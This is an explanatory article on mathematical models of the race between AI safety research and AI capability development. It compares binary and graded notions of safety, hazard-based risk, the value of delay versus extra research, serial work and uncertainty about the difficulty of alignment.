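# Binary and Graded Notions of Safety in Models of the Race Between AI Safety and AI Capabilities

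## What is a model of a safety-capability race, and what can “safe” mean in one?

Companies are making artificial intelligence more capable every year, and many researchers, including some who run those companies, think a sufficiently capable system could cause a catastrophe. "Catastrophe" here usually means human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Other researchers, often inside the same companies, work on preventing this. A model of a safety-capability race is a simplified mathematical description of the two efforts going on side by side. Economists, philosophers and forecasters use such models to work out how the probability of catastrophe depends on what people do.

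The race is between work on AI safety and work on AI capabilities. Several of the models also include rival companies, but a developer with no competitors could still build something dangerous before anyone knew how to make it safe.

### Capability and safety stock

Capability is how much an AI system can do. Real systems are better at some tasks than others, but modellers reduce their abilities to one number. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses an index that equals 0 when an AI fully automates software engineering and 1 when an AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The capability frontier is the level reached by the most capable AI developed so far.

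The other quantity is the safety stock, S, the accumulated result of safety work up to a given time. Safety work includes alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside them) and testing. S is a stock in the economist's sense because it lasts, so a method discovered this year can still protect next year's stronger systems. Some modellers measure S in money or researcher-years spent. Gan instead measures its effect, choosing the unit so that adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger from a system of given capability developed at a given pace.

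Safety research and capability research draw on the same resources, above all compute, meaning chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. In Gan's scenario, a company developing at full speed puts half its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. These shares are illustrative assumptions, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

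### The two decisions

Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models how much a philanthropist should spend on safety work, and when. The funder supplies estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, how difficult safety is, how fast capital grows and how quickly the returns to research diminish, and the model produces a spending schedule. An earlier paper, Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), studies the choice between working on a risk now or later when its timing is unknown.

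The other decision is whether to slow capabilities down. Pacing means developing them more slowly than possible, or pausing altogether, so that safety work can catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, argued for pacing because he thought investment in preventing risks was no longer enough by itself. In 2023, when some people were already calling for a pause, he thought there was little to do with the extra time because AI systems were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. He now thinks current systems are a rich source of evidence, and that another year or two of work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

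His change of mind shows how closely the decisions depend on each other. As Gan points out, a delay is worth something only if safety research reduces the danger in that time. Safety research, in turn, is worth more if there is time left to do it. A model that misrepresents how safety work affects danger will therefore lead to bad advice on both delay and research.

### Deadline and difficulty

The simplest way to draw that link needs just two more terms. The deadline, T, is the date at which someone builds or launches AI dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. What counts is the safety stock on that date, S(T). (Gan's “development deadline” is something else, a limit on how many months late a capability milestone may arrive.)

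Difficulty, D, is the amount of safety stock that it takes to solve the problem. The definition comes from *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which concerns research problems in general. The article assumes a critical threshold: once people have spent D resources the problem is completely solved, and before that it is not solved at all. Applied to AI, this gives the basic solved-or-unsolved model, or binary model:

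- if S(T) ≥ D, there is no catastrophe;
- if S(T) < D, there is one.

Suppose D were 1,000 researcher-years. A field that had done 990 by the deadline would fail as badly as one that had done 10, and a field that had done 2,000 would be no safer than one that had stopped at 1,000. In a milder version, catastrophe below the threshold is highly probable rather than certain. The jump in safety at D is then smaller, but work that ends short of D still achieves nothing. In practice nobody knows D beforehand, and the article addresses this problem.

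A graded-risk model has no such jump. Each addition to S lowers the probability of catastrophe, by a lot or a little, without S having to reach a threshold first. Many graded models express the risk as a rate over time, so describing them requires some terms from survival analysis.

### Hazard and cumulative hazard

Hazard is the rate per unit of time at which catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Actuaries use the same idea for deaths, and engineers use it for machine failures. If the hazard is 0.01 per month, a world that has avoided catastrophe so far has roughly a 1 percent chance of one in the coming month.

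Hazard added up over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. At 0.01 a month for a year, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. This is close to the probability of a catastrophe during the year, but slightly above it, because a catastrophe in March leaves nothing for April's hazard to act on. To get the probability, start with survival. If the hazard is λ, the chance of surviving a very short interval dt is about 1 − λdt. Multiplying these chances together over the whole period gives e^(−H), and the probability of catastrophe is whatever is left over:

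P = 1 − e^(−H)

With H = 0.12, this is about 0.11, so a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

For small risks, H and P are nearly interchangeable. For large ones they differ, because cumulative hazard can rise without limit while the probability only approaches 1, and confusing them makes it easy to misread a result. Gan's scenario starts from a 75 percent probability of catastrophe if development runs at full speed, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Halving that H lowers the probability to 50 percent, not 37.5 percent.

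Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply the same formula to technology as a whole in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They plot hazard over time and call the area under the curve cumulative risk. In their model, the probability that civilisation survives is e raised to the power of minus that area.

### State risk and step risk

Hazard can come from two sources, and slowing down affects them differently.

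State risk accrues for as long as a dangerous situation lasts. A family living on a flood plain runs a state risk, since each further year in the house adds another chance of a flood. Step risk comes from making a move, and does not depend on how long the move takes or how long it is put off. Crossing a busy road is a step risk. Waiting on the kerb for an hour first does not add to the danger, though using some of that time to look for a safer place to cross may reduce it. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and gives asteroid strikes as the standard state risk, since without some means of deflection, a strike by 2030 is more probable than a strike by 2029.

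For AI, state risk is the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world at all. The longer it operates, the more opportunities it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts both into one formula for the hazard λ, with F for capability and dF/dt for the speed at which it rises:

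λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the state risk of being at capability F for a unit of time. The term with k(F) is step risk, which disappears when development stops because dF/dt is then zero. Over a short time dt it contributes k(F) × dF/dt × dt, or k(F) × dF. For a given safety stock, step risk therefore depends on how far capability moves, not how quickly. Both terms shrink as S grows, with no threshold, so this is a graded-risk model. In Gan's baseline scenario, a year of safety research at the full-speed share adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. That figure depends on forecasters' judgements about how much risk regulation could remove, which Gan used to fit the model.

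People disagree about whether AI is mostly a state risk or a step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats the arrival of superintelligence as a pure step risk. The danger spikes when the system appears and then stops accumulating, because either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned superintelligence can prevent further ones. In that account, the state risks come from other sources, such as nuclear war and asteroids, and accumulate until superintelligence arrives. Gan's baseline instead splits the danger from AI itself evenly between state and step risk, and much of the later argument about pacing depends on this assumption.

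### Four places where a yes-or-no can enter

People who call safety “binary” may mean any of several things. A model can contain a yes-or-no distinction in at least four places, and “safe” means something different in each.

| Where the yes-or-no enters | What “safe” then means | The same thing by degrees |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | No catastrophe happens | The future goes better or worse |
| The state of research | The problem is solved | More research means less danger |
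| A developer's choice | The developer is careful | The developer picks how much to spend on safety |
| The rule for accepting a risk | The risk is under a limit | A larger risk needs a larger benefit to justify it |

These are independent. Most models are binary in one place and graded in another, and misunderstandings start with this combination.

A model could limit each company's choice to two options, careful and careless, and still let research lower the danger gradually. A careful company might run a 5 percent risk and a careless one 20 percent, with both figures falling as knowledge accumulates. Other models make the choice itself a matter of degree. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but slows them down.

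Rules for accepting risk are usually yes-or-no, even when everything they depend on is graded. *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal from the AI Futures Project, gives the example of a rule that each company must incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month. A company at 0.9 percent may continue and one at 1.1 percent must change course, although the danger is almost the same. Regulators need a line somewhere, so supporting the rule doesn't require believing that something special happens at 1 percent. The proposal also includes a minimum share of compute (25 percent, for instance) for published safety research, which sets a minimum for effort but doesn't cap the resulting risk.

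A model can define "solved" as a limit on acceptable risk and still treat safety as graded. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests calling the alignment problem solved once the step risk from superintelligence has fallen to some low probability, such as 1 in 1,000. The starting risk is a guess of 50 percent, and each year of research removes about one percentage point, so the problem needs around 50 years. After 25 years the risk would be 25 percent, and a world that had to launch superintelligence then would be much better off than if it had done no research. If safety were instead binary, with a threshold at 50 years of work, the first 25 years would not have reduced the risk at all. To tell whether a model is binary or graded, one therefore needs to know what it implies for a half-solved problem.

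Almost all of these models allow only two outcomes, catastrophe or no catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call existential catastrophe a “binary event”, though the hazard that leads to it varies continuously in their equations. In *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, two players divide their resources between capabilities and safety. The outcome is either fully good or fully bad, and the players' choices affect only the probability of each. Few models include intermediate outcomes, though one could, for example, score an outcome by the share of the world's resources that AI systems end up using for human purposes.

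Safety can come in degrees even though humanity either survives or doesn't. A patient also either survives an operation or doesn't, and surgeons still have good reason to prefer a 2 percent risk of death to a 4 percent one. The outcome is yes-or-no in both the binary model and the graded one, but the models differ in how the probability of catastrophe depends on S. In the binary model, it stays constant until S reaches D and then drops, while in the graded model it falls with every increase in S. This difference affects the marginal value of safety work, which is the increase in the probability of avoiding catastrophe from one more unit of that work.

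Public debate mixes binary and graded notions of safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) takes a graded view. He argues that building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds, because careful training and good safeguards can make the risks very small, though never precisely zero. The headline of Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* uses the language of a threshold, but the article also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of AI-caused human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Such an estimate is consistent with either model. Someone might give a probability between 0 and 1 because they think each advance in safety reduces the danger a little, or because they believe in a threshold but don't know where it is.

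## How much is one more unit of safety work worth under each notion?

A funder would want to know how much one more year of a safety researcher's time would lower the probability of catastrophe. In a binary model, this depends on how likely the deadline is to fall close to the date when the field finishes its work. In a graded-risk model, it depends on how large the risk already is and which of several formulas relates the safety stock to the risk.

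### The binary model when difficulty is known

Suppose researchers know the difficulty D, and the field completes s units of safety work a year, starting from nothing. It will finish after D/s years. Call this the completion date. Humanity avoids catastrophe if the deadline T comes no earlier:

D/s ≤ T

Nobody knows the deadline, T, so a probability density, f(t), represents beliefs about it. A density of 0.1 at year 10 means the deadline has about a 10 percent chance of falling in the year around that date. The probability of success is the probability that the deadline falls on or after the completion date.

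Now give the field one extra unit of work, on top of what it would have done anyway. It finishes 1/s years sooner. This changes the outcome only if the deadline falls in the gap between the new completion date and the old one. The gap is 1/s years long, so the chance of that is about f(D/s) × 1/s:

marginal value of one unit ≈ f(D/s) / s

A whole year's worth of extra work, s units, is therefore worth about f(D/s), the probability density of the deadline at the completion date.

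If D = 30 and s = 3, the field finishes in year 10. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between year 5 and year 15, the density is 0.1 and the field has a 50 percent chance of finishing in time. Three more units move completion up to year 9 and raise that chance to 60 percent. If the deadline will instead fall between year 1 and year 6, the density at year 10 is zero and the extra units add nothing, because the field still finishes too late.

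A larger amount would still help in the second case. The first twelve extra units don't raise the chance of survival, because they only bring the completion date forward to year 6, the latest the deadline could fall. The next three bring it to year 5 and add 20 percentage points to that chance. A donor who can pay for only three units would do better to spend the money on something else, but five such donors acting together would raise the chance of survival from zero to 20 percent. A donor who considers only the marginal value of a small gift will put it at zero, which is correct unless the others give too.

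Extra work is also worth nothing when the field has plenty of time. If the field will finish in year 10 and the deadline falls somewhere between year 12 and year 20, it will succeed without the extra work. One more unit of work has high value only when the field might finish close to the deadline.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will have transformative effects, and that planners should take this uncertainty seriously. Broad uncertainty makes extreme values for an extra unit of safety work less common. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between year 1 and year 41, the probability density is 0.025 per year throughout. Three extra units then add 2.5 percentage points to the chance of finishing before the deadline, whether the field would otherwise have finished in year 10 or year 30. Uncertainty about D would spread out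 the completion date in a similar way.

An extra unit of safety work counts the same towards D whether it arrives in the first year or the eighth, as long as it arrives before the field finishes.

### Delay as a substitute for work

If governments or companies delay the deadline by a year while safety researchers carry on as before, the field succeeds when D/s ≤ T + 1, or equivalently D/s − 1 ≤ T. If instead the deadline stays put and the field receives s extra units of work, it succeeds when (D − s)/s ≤ T, which is the same condition. A year of delay and a year's worth of extra work are therefore exact substitutes, whatever anyone believes about the deadline. In the example, each raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 percent. When the deadline falls between years 1 and 6, the first twelve extra units don't change the chance of success, but any beyond that raise it. Two years of delay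 plus six extra units reach the same point.

One argument for working on delay rests on this exchange rate. In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez recommended that 40 to 60 percent of alignment researchers focus on "buying time", compared with the roughly 20 percent they thought were doing so. Their main reason was that a year of delay gives every alignment researcher another year to work. In a field of 300 people, that adds 300 researcher-years, so someone who delays the deadline by little more than a day adds as much research time as a colleague works in a year. They also thought the best alignment researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. If so, a median researcher could do far more good by buying time for the best researchers than by doing alignment research.

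But delay may be correspondingly hard to achieve. Suppose 30,000 people work on capabilities, and a year of persuasion takes one of them out of the field for a year. That postpones the deadline by roughly 1/30,000 of a year, which gives a safety field of 300 people an extra 300/30,000, or 0.01, researcher-years. Persuasion would need to be a hundred times as effective to match ordinary research. Larsen and colleagues hoped to achieve this with projects that could slow several companies at once, such as tests that reveal dangerous behaviour in a model before its release.

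The exchange rate also changes if the field becomes more productive. A year of delay is then worth what researchers get done in a year near the completion date, which could be much more than they get done in a year now. Larsen and colleagues thought it plausible that a year of alignment research with AI assistants would be worth five to ten years of research at the 2022 rate. If so, a year's delay after such assistants arrive would be worth the same five to ten years. But slowing AI in general would also postpone the assistants, so the extra year would come before the productive period.

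The substitution holds only if safety work continues while capabilities are delayed. A numerical example in Wei Dai's comment on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this. ("FAI" is Friendly AI, an older name for AI that reliably acts in humanity's interests.) Dai supposed that unsafe AI needs 1,000 units of work and receives 10 a year, while safe AI needs 2,000 and receives one a year. Unsafe AI then arrives after 100 years if the economy doesn't grow, and after about 35 if growth raises both efforts by 5 percent a year. Dai preferred the slow economy because it left more time for "something to happen" that would change the odds.

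Yet in both economies the safety field has done exactly 100 of its 2,000 units when unsafe AI arrives, because growth scales safety and capabilities work equally. If nothing else changes, the extra 65 years make no difference to the outcome. A slowdown substitutes for safety work only if it slows capabilities rather than everything.

Moving compute from capability research to safety research adds safety work and also delays the deadline. In the binary model, δ extra units of work and a delay of Δ years are together worth about f(D/s) × (δ/s + Δ). Taking the same compute from customers would add the work but not the delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two sources in a graded model by how much danger each removes per unit of service that customers lose. Capability research isn't always the better source in that model, because delay also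 makes customers wait for better models and for the compute that becomes free once capability research ends. In Gan's baseline, it is the better source only if finishing it would raise the services customers receive by less than 34 percent. If danger accumulates during the delay, a year of delay would also be worth less than a year's worth of safety work.

### Work that more people cannot speed up

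We have assumed so far that units of work are interchangeable, so twice as many researchers finish in half the time. But some research has to be done in order. For example, a proof may need a concept that nobody will think of until an earlier theory has failed, and hiring more people won't let them skip that theory. Such work is called serial, and work that separate people can do side by side is called parallel.

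Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, relied on this difference when he suggested that slower economic growth might be good news. He expected safe AI to need more "serial research depth" than unsafe AI. He thought developers could assemble unsafe AI from many separately developed pieces and that it would gain more from brute computing power, so growth would help it more. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the argument depends on many claims that are unlikely to all be true, so this was probably not the most important effect of growth.

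Nate Soares, also of MIRI, later illustrated the argument about serial work with numbers. Suppose that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that can be done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces of 25 years each, which extra people can't speed up. Now suppose that AGI is 26 years away, and somebody offers to complete all 900 parallel years in a way that brings AGI forward by two years. The offer would finish nine tenths of the work, but AGI would arrive after 24 years, when each of the four serial pieces still needed another year. Accepting it would therefore turn success into failure.

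Soares criticised a common argument that research advancing both alignment and capabilities is good on balance if it advances alignment more. He argued that this compares the wrong quantities if the research advances alignment work that can be done in parallel but shortens the time left for work that must be done serially.

Write L for the length in years of the longest serial piece, and D now for the parallel work alone. If both kinds of work start together, the completion date becomes

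max(D/s, L)

As long as D/s is larger than L, the earlier results hold. Once L is larger, more parallel work has a marginal value of zero, while a year of delay is still worth about f(L). Delay can still replace work, but not the other way around. In the example with D = 30 and s = 3, suppose that one piece of theory takes 9.5 years however many people join in. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between years 5 and 15, three extra units of parallel work bring completion forward by only six months and add 5 percentage points instead of 10. Any further parallel work adds nothing, while a year of delay still adds the full 10.

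It is unclear how much of alignment research has to be done serially. Soares based his view partly on the history of mathematics and physics, where a generation often has to grow up with a flawed framework before somebody finds a better one. He also noticed that gifted newcomers to alignment usually started their own line of research instead of speeding up an existing one. If every line takes 30 years, starting more of them doesn't bring the solution any closer.

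This conclusion is weaker if lines of research differ in length. Suppose each line would independently succeed after between 20 and 40 years, with every duration in that range equally likely. One line takes 30 years on average, the quickest of four takes 24, and the quickest of nine takes 22. Adding people therefore helps, but with rapidly diminishing returns, and the time never falls below 20 years.

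Soares thought that theoretical work on how minds pursue goals was mostly serial, and that observing how current systems behave was mostly parallel. So his conclusion matters most to people who think alignment requires a new theory. People who expect engineering and large-scale testing to solve it have reason to set L low, perhaps low enough to ignore. Toby Ord, writing in 2014 for the Global Priorities Project, listed serial depth among the reasons for starting some research early, but called it the factor he was least certain of. The examples he knew from business seemed to involve delays of a couple of years at most, far less than Soares's 25.

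Serial work doesn't have to take a fixed number of calendar years, either. Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, made this point in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky. Economic growth without much population growth lets each person get more done in a lifetime. One person can then do in sequence work that would otherwise have passed between several people, which favours serial research. On her account, growth resembles slowing down time more than speeding it up.

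AI that does research could have the same effect on a much larger scale. A piece of theory that takes a person 25 years might take a faster thinker two or three. This helps only if L shrinks faster than the deadline approaches, and *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* gives some reasons to doubt that it will. The article rates ten areas of research by how readily AI could accelerate them. Safety areas average 5.21 out of 10 and capability areas 6.45. Alignment theory, the area most likely to be serial, scores lowest, at 4.04, mainly because its progress is hard to verify and depends on insight. The author spent about a week on these ratings and calls the model highly uncertain, and the low marks for insight reflect what language models could do at the time. One reader objected that capability research might slow down, since developers will need a long time to evaluate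 systems built for tasks that take weeks.

### Three graded curves

In a graded-risk model, the marginal value of safety work is the slope of the curve relating S to the probability of survival. Modellers have used several curves, which we can compare by choosing the unit of S so that one more unit has the same effect on a very small risk in each.

#### A constant share of the remaining risk

The simplest curve is

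P = p₀ × e^(−gS)

P is the probability of catastrophe, p₀ is what it would be without any safety work, and g determines how much each unit removes. Differentiating gives the marginal value:

−dP/dS = g × p₀ × e^(−gS) = gP

One more unit of safety work is worth an amount proportional to the risk that remains, so each unit is worth less than the one before. With g = 0.1, each unit removes just under 10 percent of the remaining risk. That is 7.6 percentage points when the risk is 80 percent, and 0.76 when it is 8 percent.

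Suppose a single dangerous launch has to pass a series of independent checks. Each check catches the same share of the disasters that the others would miss, and a single catch prevents the catastrophe. Even if the risk is 99 percent, one more check that catches half of the remaining disasters would lower it to 49.5 percent.

#### A constant share of the cumulative hazard

Gan's models apply the safety stock to the hazard instead. If H₀ is the cumulative hazard without safety work, then

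H = H₀ × e^(−S), and the probability of survival is e^(−H)

Adding to S lowers H at the rate H, and lowering H raises survival at the rate e^(−H). By the chain rule, the marginal value is the product:

H × e^(−H)

This is small when H is small, because little danger is left to remove, and when H is large, because e^(−H) is close to zero. It peaks where its derivative, (1 − H) × e^(−H), equals zero. This happens at H = 1, which is a risk of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent.

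Here the risk can be pictured as many separate chances of disaster, all of which humanity must survive. A hundred chances of 4.5 percent each add up to a 99 percent risk. Research that halves each chance would be a major engineering achievement, but it would still leave a 90 percent risk. In general, halving H takes the square root of the survival probability. Starting from 1 percent, successive halvings raise survival to 10, 32, 56 and 75 percent. The gains are 9, 22, 25 and 19 percentage points, so the second and third halvings are worth more than the first.

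This curve differs from the previous one mainly in the number of chances. The previous curve results from a single chance whose probability safety work cuts by a constant share, while this one results from many small chances.

In Gan's results, the benefit of a given budget of safety compute depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe at full speed. If that probability is 75 percent, spending the budget mostly early lowers it to 51 percent, a drop of 24 points. If it is 25 percent, the same budget lowers it to 14 percent, a drop of 11 points, although cumulative hazard falls by nearly half in both cases. Early spending is best in Gan's model because knowledge acquired early protects against more of the hazard still to come, whereas in the binary model only the total at the deadline matters.

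All three curves show returns to S, which are different from returns to spending. In Gan's baseline, half of safety learning happens without any dedicated compute, and the other half grows only with the square root of the share of compute devoted to it. Five times the compute therefore makes learning about 1.6 times as fast. Raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk from 75 to 53.6 percent. Returns to spending can diminish even where returns to S are increasing.

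#### A constant factor on the odds

The third curve applies safety work to the odds. If Q is the probability of survival, the odds of survival are Q/(1 − Q), so a probability of 75 percent means odds of 3 to 1. Each unit of S multiplies the odds by a constant, or equivalently adds a constant to their logarithm:

ln[Q/(1 − Q)] = c + S

Here c stands for the log odds without any safety work. Solving for Q gives an S-shaped curve, the logistic:

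Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + S)))

The curve's slope is Q × (1 − Q), or P × (1 − P). It is steepest when the risk is 50 percent and falls equally on either side, so reducing the risk from 99 to 98 percent takes as much work as reducing it from 2 to 1 percent.

Yudkowsky introduced this "logistic success curve" in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue from 2017. Amber, an investor in a drone company whose boss doesn't worry about security, asks a security expert named Coral for help. Amber says that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0 to 10 percent would be very valuable. Coral answers that hard work multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1, some tactful advice might improve them fivefold to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0 percent. A project with a 15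 percent chance would be on the useful part of the curve, where it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30 or 80 percent.

Coral's fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15 percent chance of success to 47 percent. If the odds were a million to one against, it would take almost nine such improvements to make success as likely as failure.

In 2022 Yudkowsky applied the same curve to humanity as a whole, in a post announcing a strategy of "Death With Dignity". *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises the post as claiming that humanity is very probably doomed, that people should maximise the log odds of its survival, and that they can do so by trying to die with dignity. Yudkowsky measured dignity in log odds because the logistic curve becomes a straight line on that scale. A project that doubles a minute chance of survival adds one bit of dignity, although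 the chance still rounds to zero.

### What the curves imply when risk is very high

The table gives the slope of each curve at four levels of risk, in percentage points of risk removed per unit of S, with g set to 1. A small addition, such as 0.01 units, removes about that fraction of the listed amount.

| Curve | 10% risk | 50% risk | 75% risk | 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share of remaining risk: P | 10.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 | 99.0 |
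| Constant share of cumulative hazard: H × e^(−H) | 9.5 | 34.7 | 34.7 | 4.6 |
| Constant factor on the odds: P × (1 − P) | 9.0 | 25.0 | 18.8 | 1.0 |

At a risk of 10 percent, the three values are nearly the same, and they converge as the risk gets smaller. We would therefore learn little from experience with fairly safe technologies about which notion to use. At 99 percent, the first value is about 21 times the second and 100 times the third. If we instead chose the unit so that the curves match at 50 percent risk, these values would be 99, 6.6 and 2, which are still far apart.

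The three curves also differ for larger amounts of work. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the risk on the first curve, halves the cumulative hazard on the second and doubles the odds of survival on the third. Four such additions raise a 1 percent chance of survival to 94, 75 and 14 percent respectively. Gan's budget allows a similar comparison at lower risk. Given only that it cuts a 75 percent risk to 51 percent, it would cut a 25 percent risk to 17 percent on the first curve, 14 percent on the second and 10 percent on the third.

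So calling safety graded doesn't settle how much a unit of safety work is worth. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain will find safety work extremely valuable on the first curve and nearly worthless on the third, although each addition to S lowers the risk on both. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. If each percentage point of risk reduction has the same value, the same small research project at 99 percent risk would be worth a hundred times as much on the first curve as on the third. Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios, but how much is worth spending depends on how effective the spending is, and that differs across the three curves.

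The first curve is hard to defend at very high risk, because a 99 percent risk more plausibly comes from many things that could each go wrong than from a single danger that one good check would probably stop. This gives no reason to prefer either of the other two curves over the other.

On both of those, work that is nearly worthless alone can be valuable when others contribute too. On the logistic curve at 99 percent risk, one unit of S raises the chance of survival from 1 to 2.7 percent. If other people have already contributed four units, the same unit raises it from 36 to 60 percent. Both contributions are equal in log odds, which makes log odds a convenient way to credit work whose benefit depends on what others do.

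Maximising the average log odds of survival can mean choosing a lower chance of survival. Suppose a gamble would leave humanity with either a 0.1 percent or a 1 percent chance of survival, with equal probability. The overall chance is 0.55 percent, which is better than a certain 0.5 percent. But the average of the two log odds corresponds to only 0.32 percent, so anyone who maximised average log odds would turn the gamble down. When a reader raised this problem, Yudkowsky compared his rule to that of a gambler who stakes only a fraction of his money because he expects more bets later. The long-run aim is still the probability itself, and log odds are a guide for the short run, while survival is improbable and further chances to improve it are likely to come.

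Suppose someone who is unsure how bad the situation is gives a 90 percent probability to the risk being 99.9 percent, and a 10 percent probability to its being 50 percent. On the logistic curve, more than 95 percent of the expected value of an extra unit of safety work comes from the more hopeful case. It therefore seems sensible to choose work that would help in that case, though Yudkowsky warned against making a habit of this. He argued that people who assume away one unwelcome fact tend to assume away the next, and soon they are planning for a world that has almost no chance of being the real one.

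MIRI (2024) reported that it had moved its focus from technical alignment research to public communication and policy. Several of the models above could justify this move for people who think the odds are very poor. On the logistic curve, a small addition to research would not get them to the steep part, so they would want something large enough to do so. In the binary model with a long serial piece and an early deadline, they would want delay, because adding researchers would not get the work done in time. A graded model can therefore lead to much the same choice as a binary one when the risk is very high.

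## Does uncertainty about difficulty turn the binary model into a graded one?

Uncertainty about difficulty turns the binary model into a graded one for a single dangerous launch. Because nobody knows the difficulty D, people can only give a probability that the safety stock S has reached it. That probability rises smoothly with S, even if safety itself is all or nothing.

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt draws two graphs of the same problem, a step at D for hindsight and a gentle slope for foresight. The second graph slopes gently because, beforehand, the step could be almost anywhere.

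Let F(S) be the probability that D is no larger than S. (This F describes beliefs about difficulty. It has nothing to do with capability, for which Gan uses the same letter.) The launch goes well if D ≤ S, so

probability of survival = F(S)

Suppose a researcher thinks D is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 units. Then 40 units of safety work have a 40 percent chance of being enough, and 41 units have a 41 percent chance. The forty-first unit will probably make no difference, but a funder who must decide beforehand should value it at one percentage point, just as if every unit removed one point of risk. In general, the marginal value of safety work is the slope F′(S), which is the probability density of D at the current safety stock.

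The conversion also works in reverse. Any graded curve on which survival never falls as S grows is also the distribution of some unknown difficulty. If survival is above zero before anyone does any safety work, that is the chance that the problem needs none. If the curve levels off below 100 percent, the gap is the chance that no amount of work would be enough. Each of the three graded curves from the previous section therefore has a binary twin:

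| Graded curve | Probability of survival | Equivalent belief about D |
|---|---|---|
| Constant share of the remaining risk | 1 − p₀e^(−gS) | D is zero with probability 1 − p₀, and otherwise exponential with mean 1/g |
| Constant share of the cumulative hazard | e^(−H₀e^(−S)) | Gumbel, centred on ln H₀ |
| Constant factor on the odds | 1/(1 + e^(−(c+S))) | Logistic, centred on −c |

The Gumbel and logistic distributions give some probability to negative difficulties, which here just means that no work is needed.

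### The Gumbel case

Gan's models use the middle row. A Gumbel distribution with centre μ and spread β gives

F(S) = exp(−e^(−(S − μ)/β))

If β = 1 and μ = ln H₀, the inner term e^(−(S − ln H₀)) equals H₀e^(−S), so F(S) = exp(−H₀e^(−S)), which is exactly the graded formula for survival. The centre, μ, is the most probable difficulty. When S reaches μ, the cumulative hazard is 1, and an extra unit of safety work raises the probability of survival most.

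Statisticians use the Gumbel distribution to model the largest of many random quantities, such as the highest level a river reaches in a year. It appears here for a similar reason. If each of the many small dangers behind the cumulative-hazard curve has its own threshold, the amount of safety work needed to prevent it, then the whole problem is solved only when S passes the highest threshold.

Some of Gan's numbers can be read both ways. A year's pause for safety research at the start of full-speed development would cut the cumulative hazard still to come from 1.386 to 0.493, raising the chance of survival from 25 to 61 percent. (Gan also counts a small hazard of 0.018 during the pause itself.)

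In binary terms, there is a 25 percent chance that the research done at full speed would be enough, a 36 percent chance that the problem needs up to a year of additional research, and a 39 percent chance that it needs more than a year. No single outcome could show which description was right. After a catastrophe, one person could blame bad luck and another could say that the problem had been too hard, even though both would have given the same odds beforehand.

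The graded formula also implies a precise belief about difficulty when it is put in binary terms. A Gumbel distribution with a spread of 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.28 units, or about 15 months of safety research at Gan's baseline rate. Few people would claim to know the difficulty of alignment that precisely, and Gan doesn't claim to. Averaging over several possible values for the productivity of safety research would widen the distribution.

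### Why the spread of beliefs matters

Suppose two funders both think D is most likely to be about 10 units, and the field has done 4. Both hold logistic beliefs, but one has a spread of 1 unit and the other a spread of 3. The confident funder puts the chance that 4 units are enough at 0.25 percent and expects further work to raise it at a rate of about 0.25 percentage points per unit of S. The unsure funder puts the chance at 12 percent and the rate at 3.5 points, 14 times as high. Once the field has done 10 units, the confident funder's rate is higher, at 25 points compared with about 8 for the unsure funder.

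Uncertainty about difficulty makes safety work more valuable far from the expected threshold and less valuable close to it. So two people who agree about how safety works and about the most likely difficulty can still disagree by a factor of ten about the value of funding more research.

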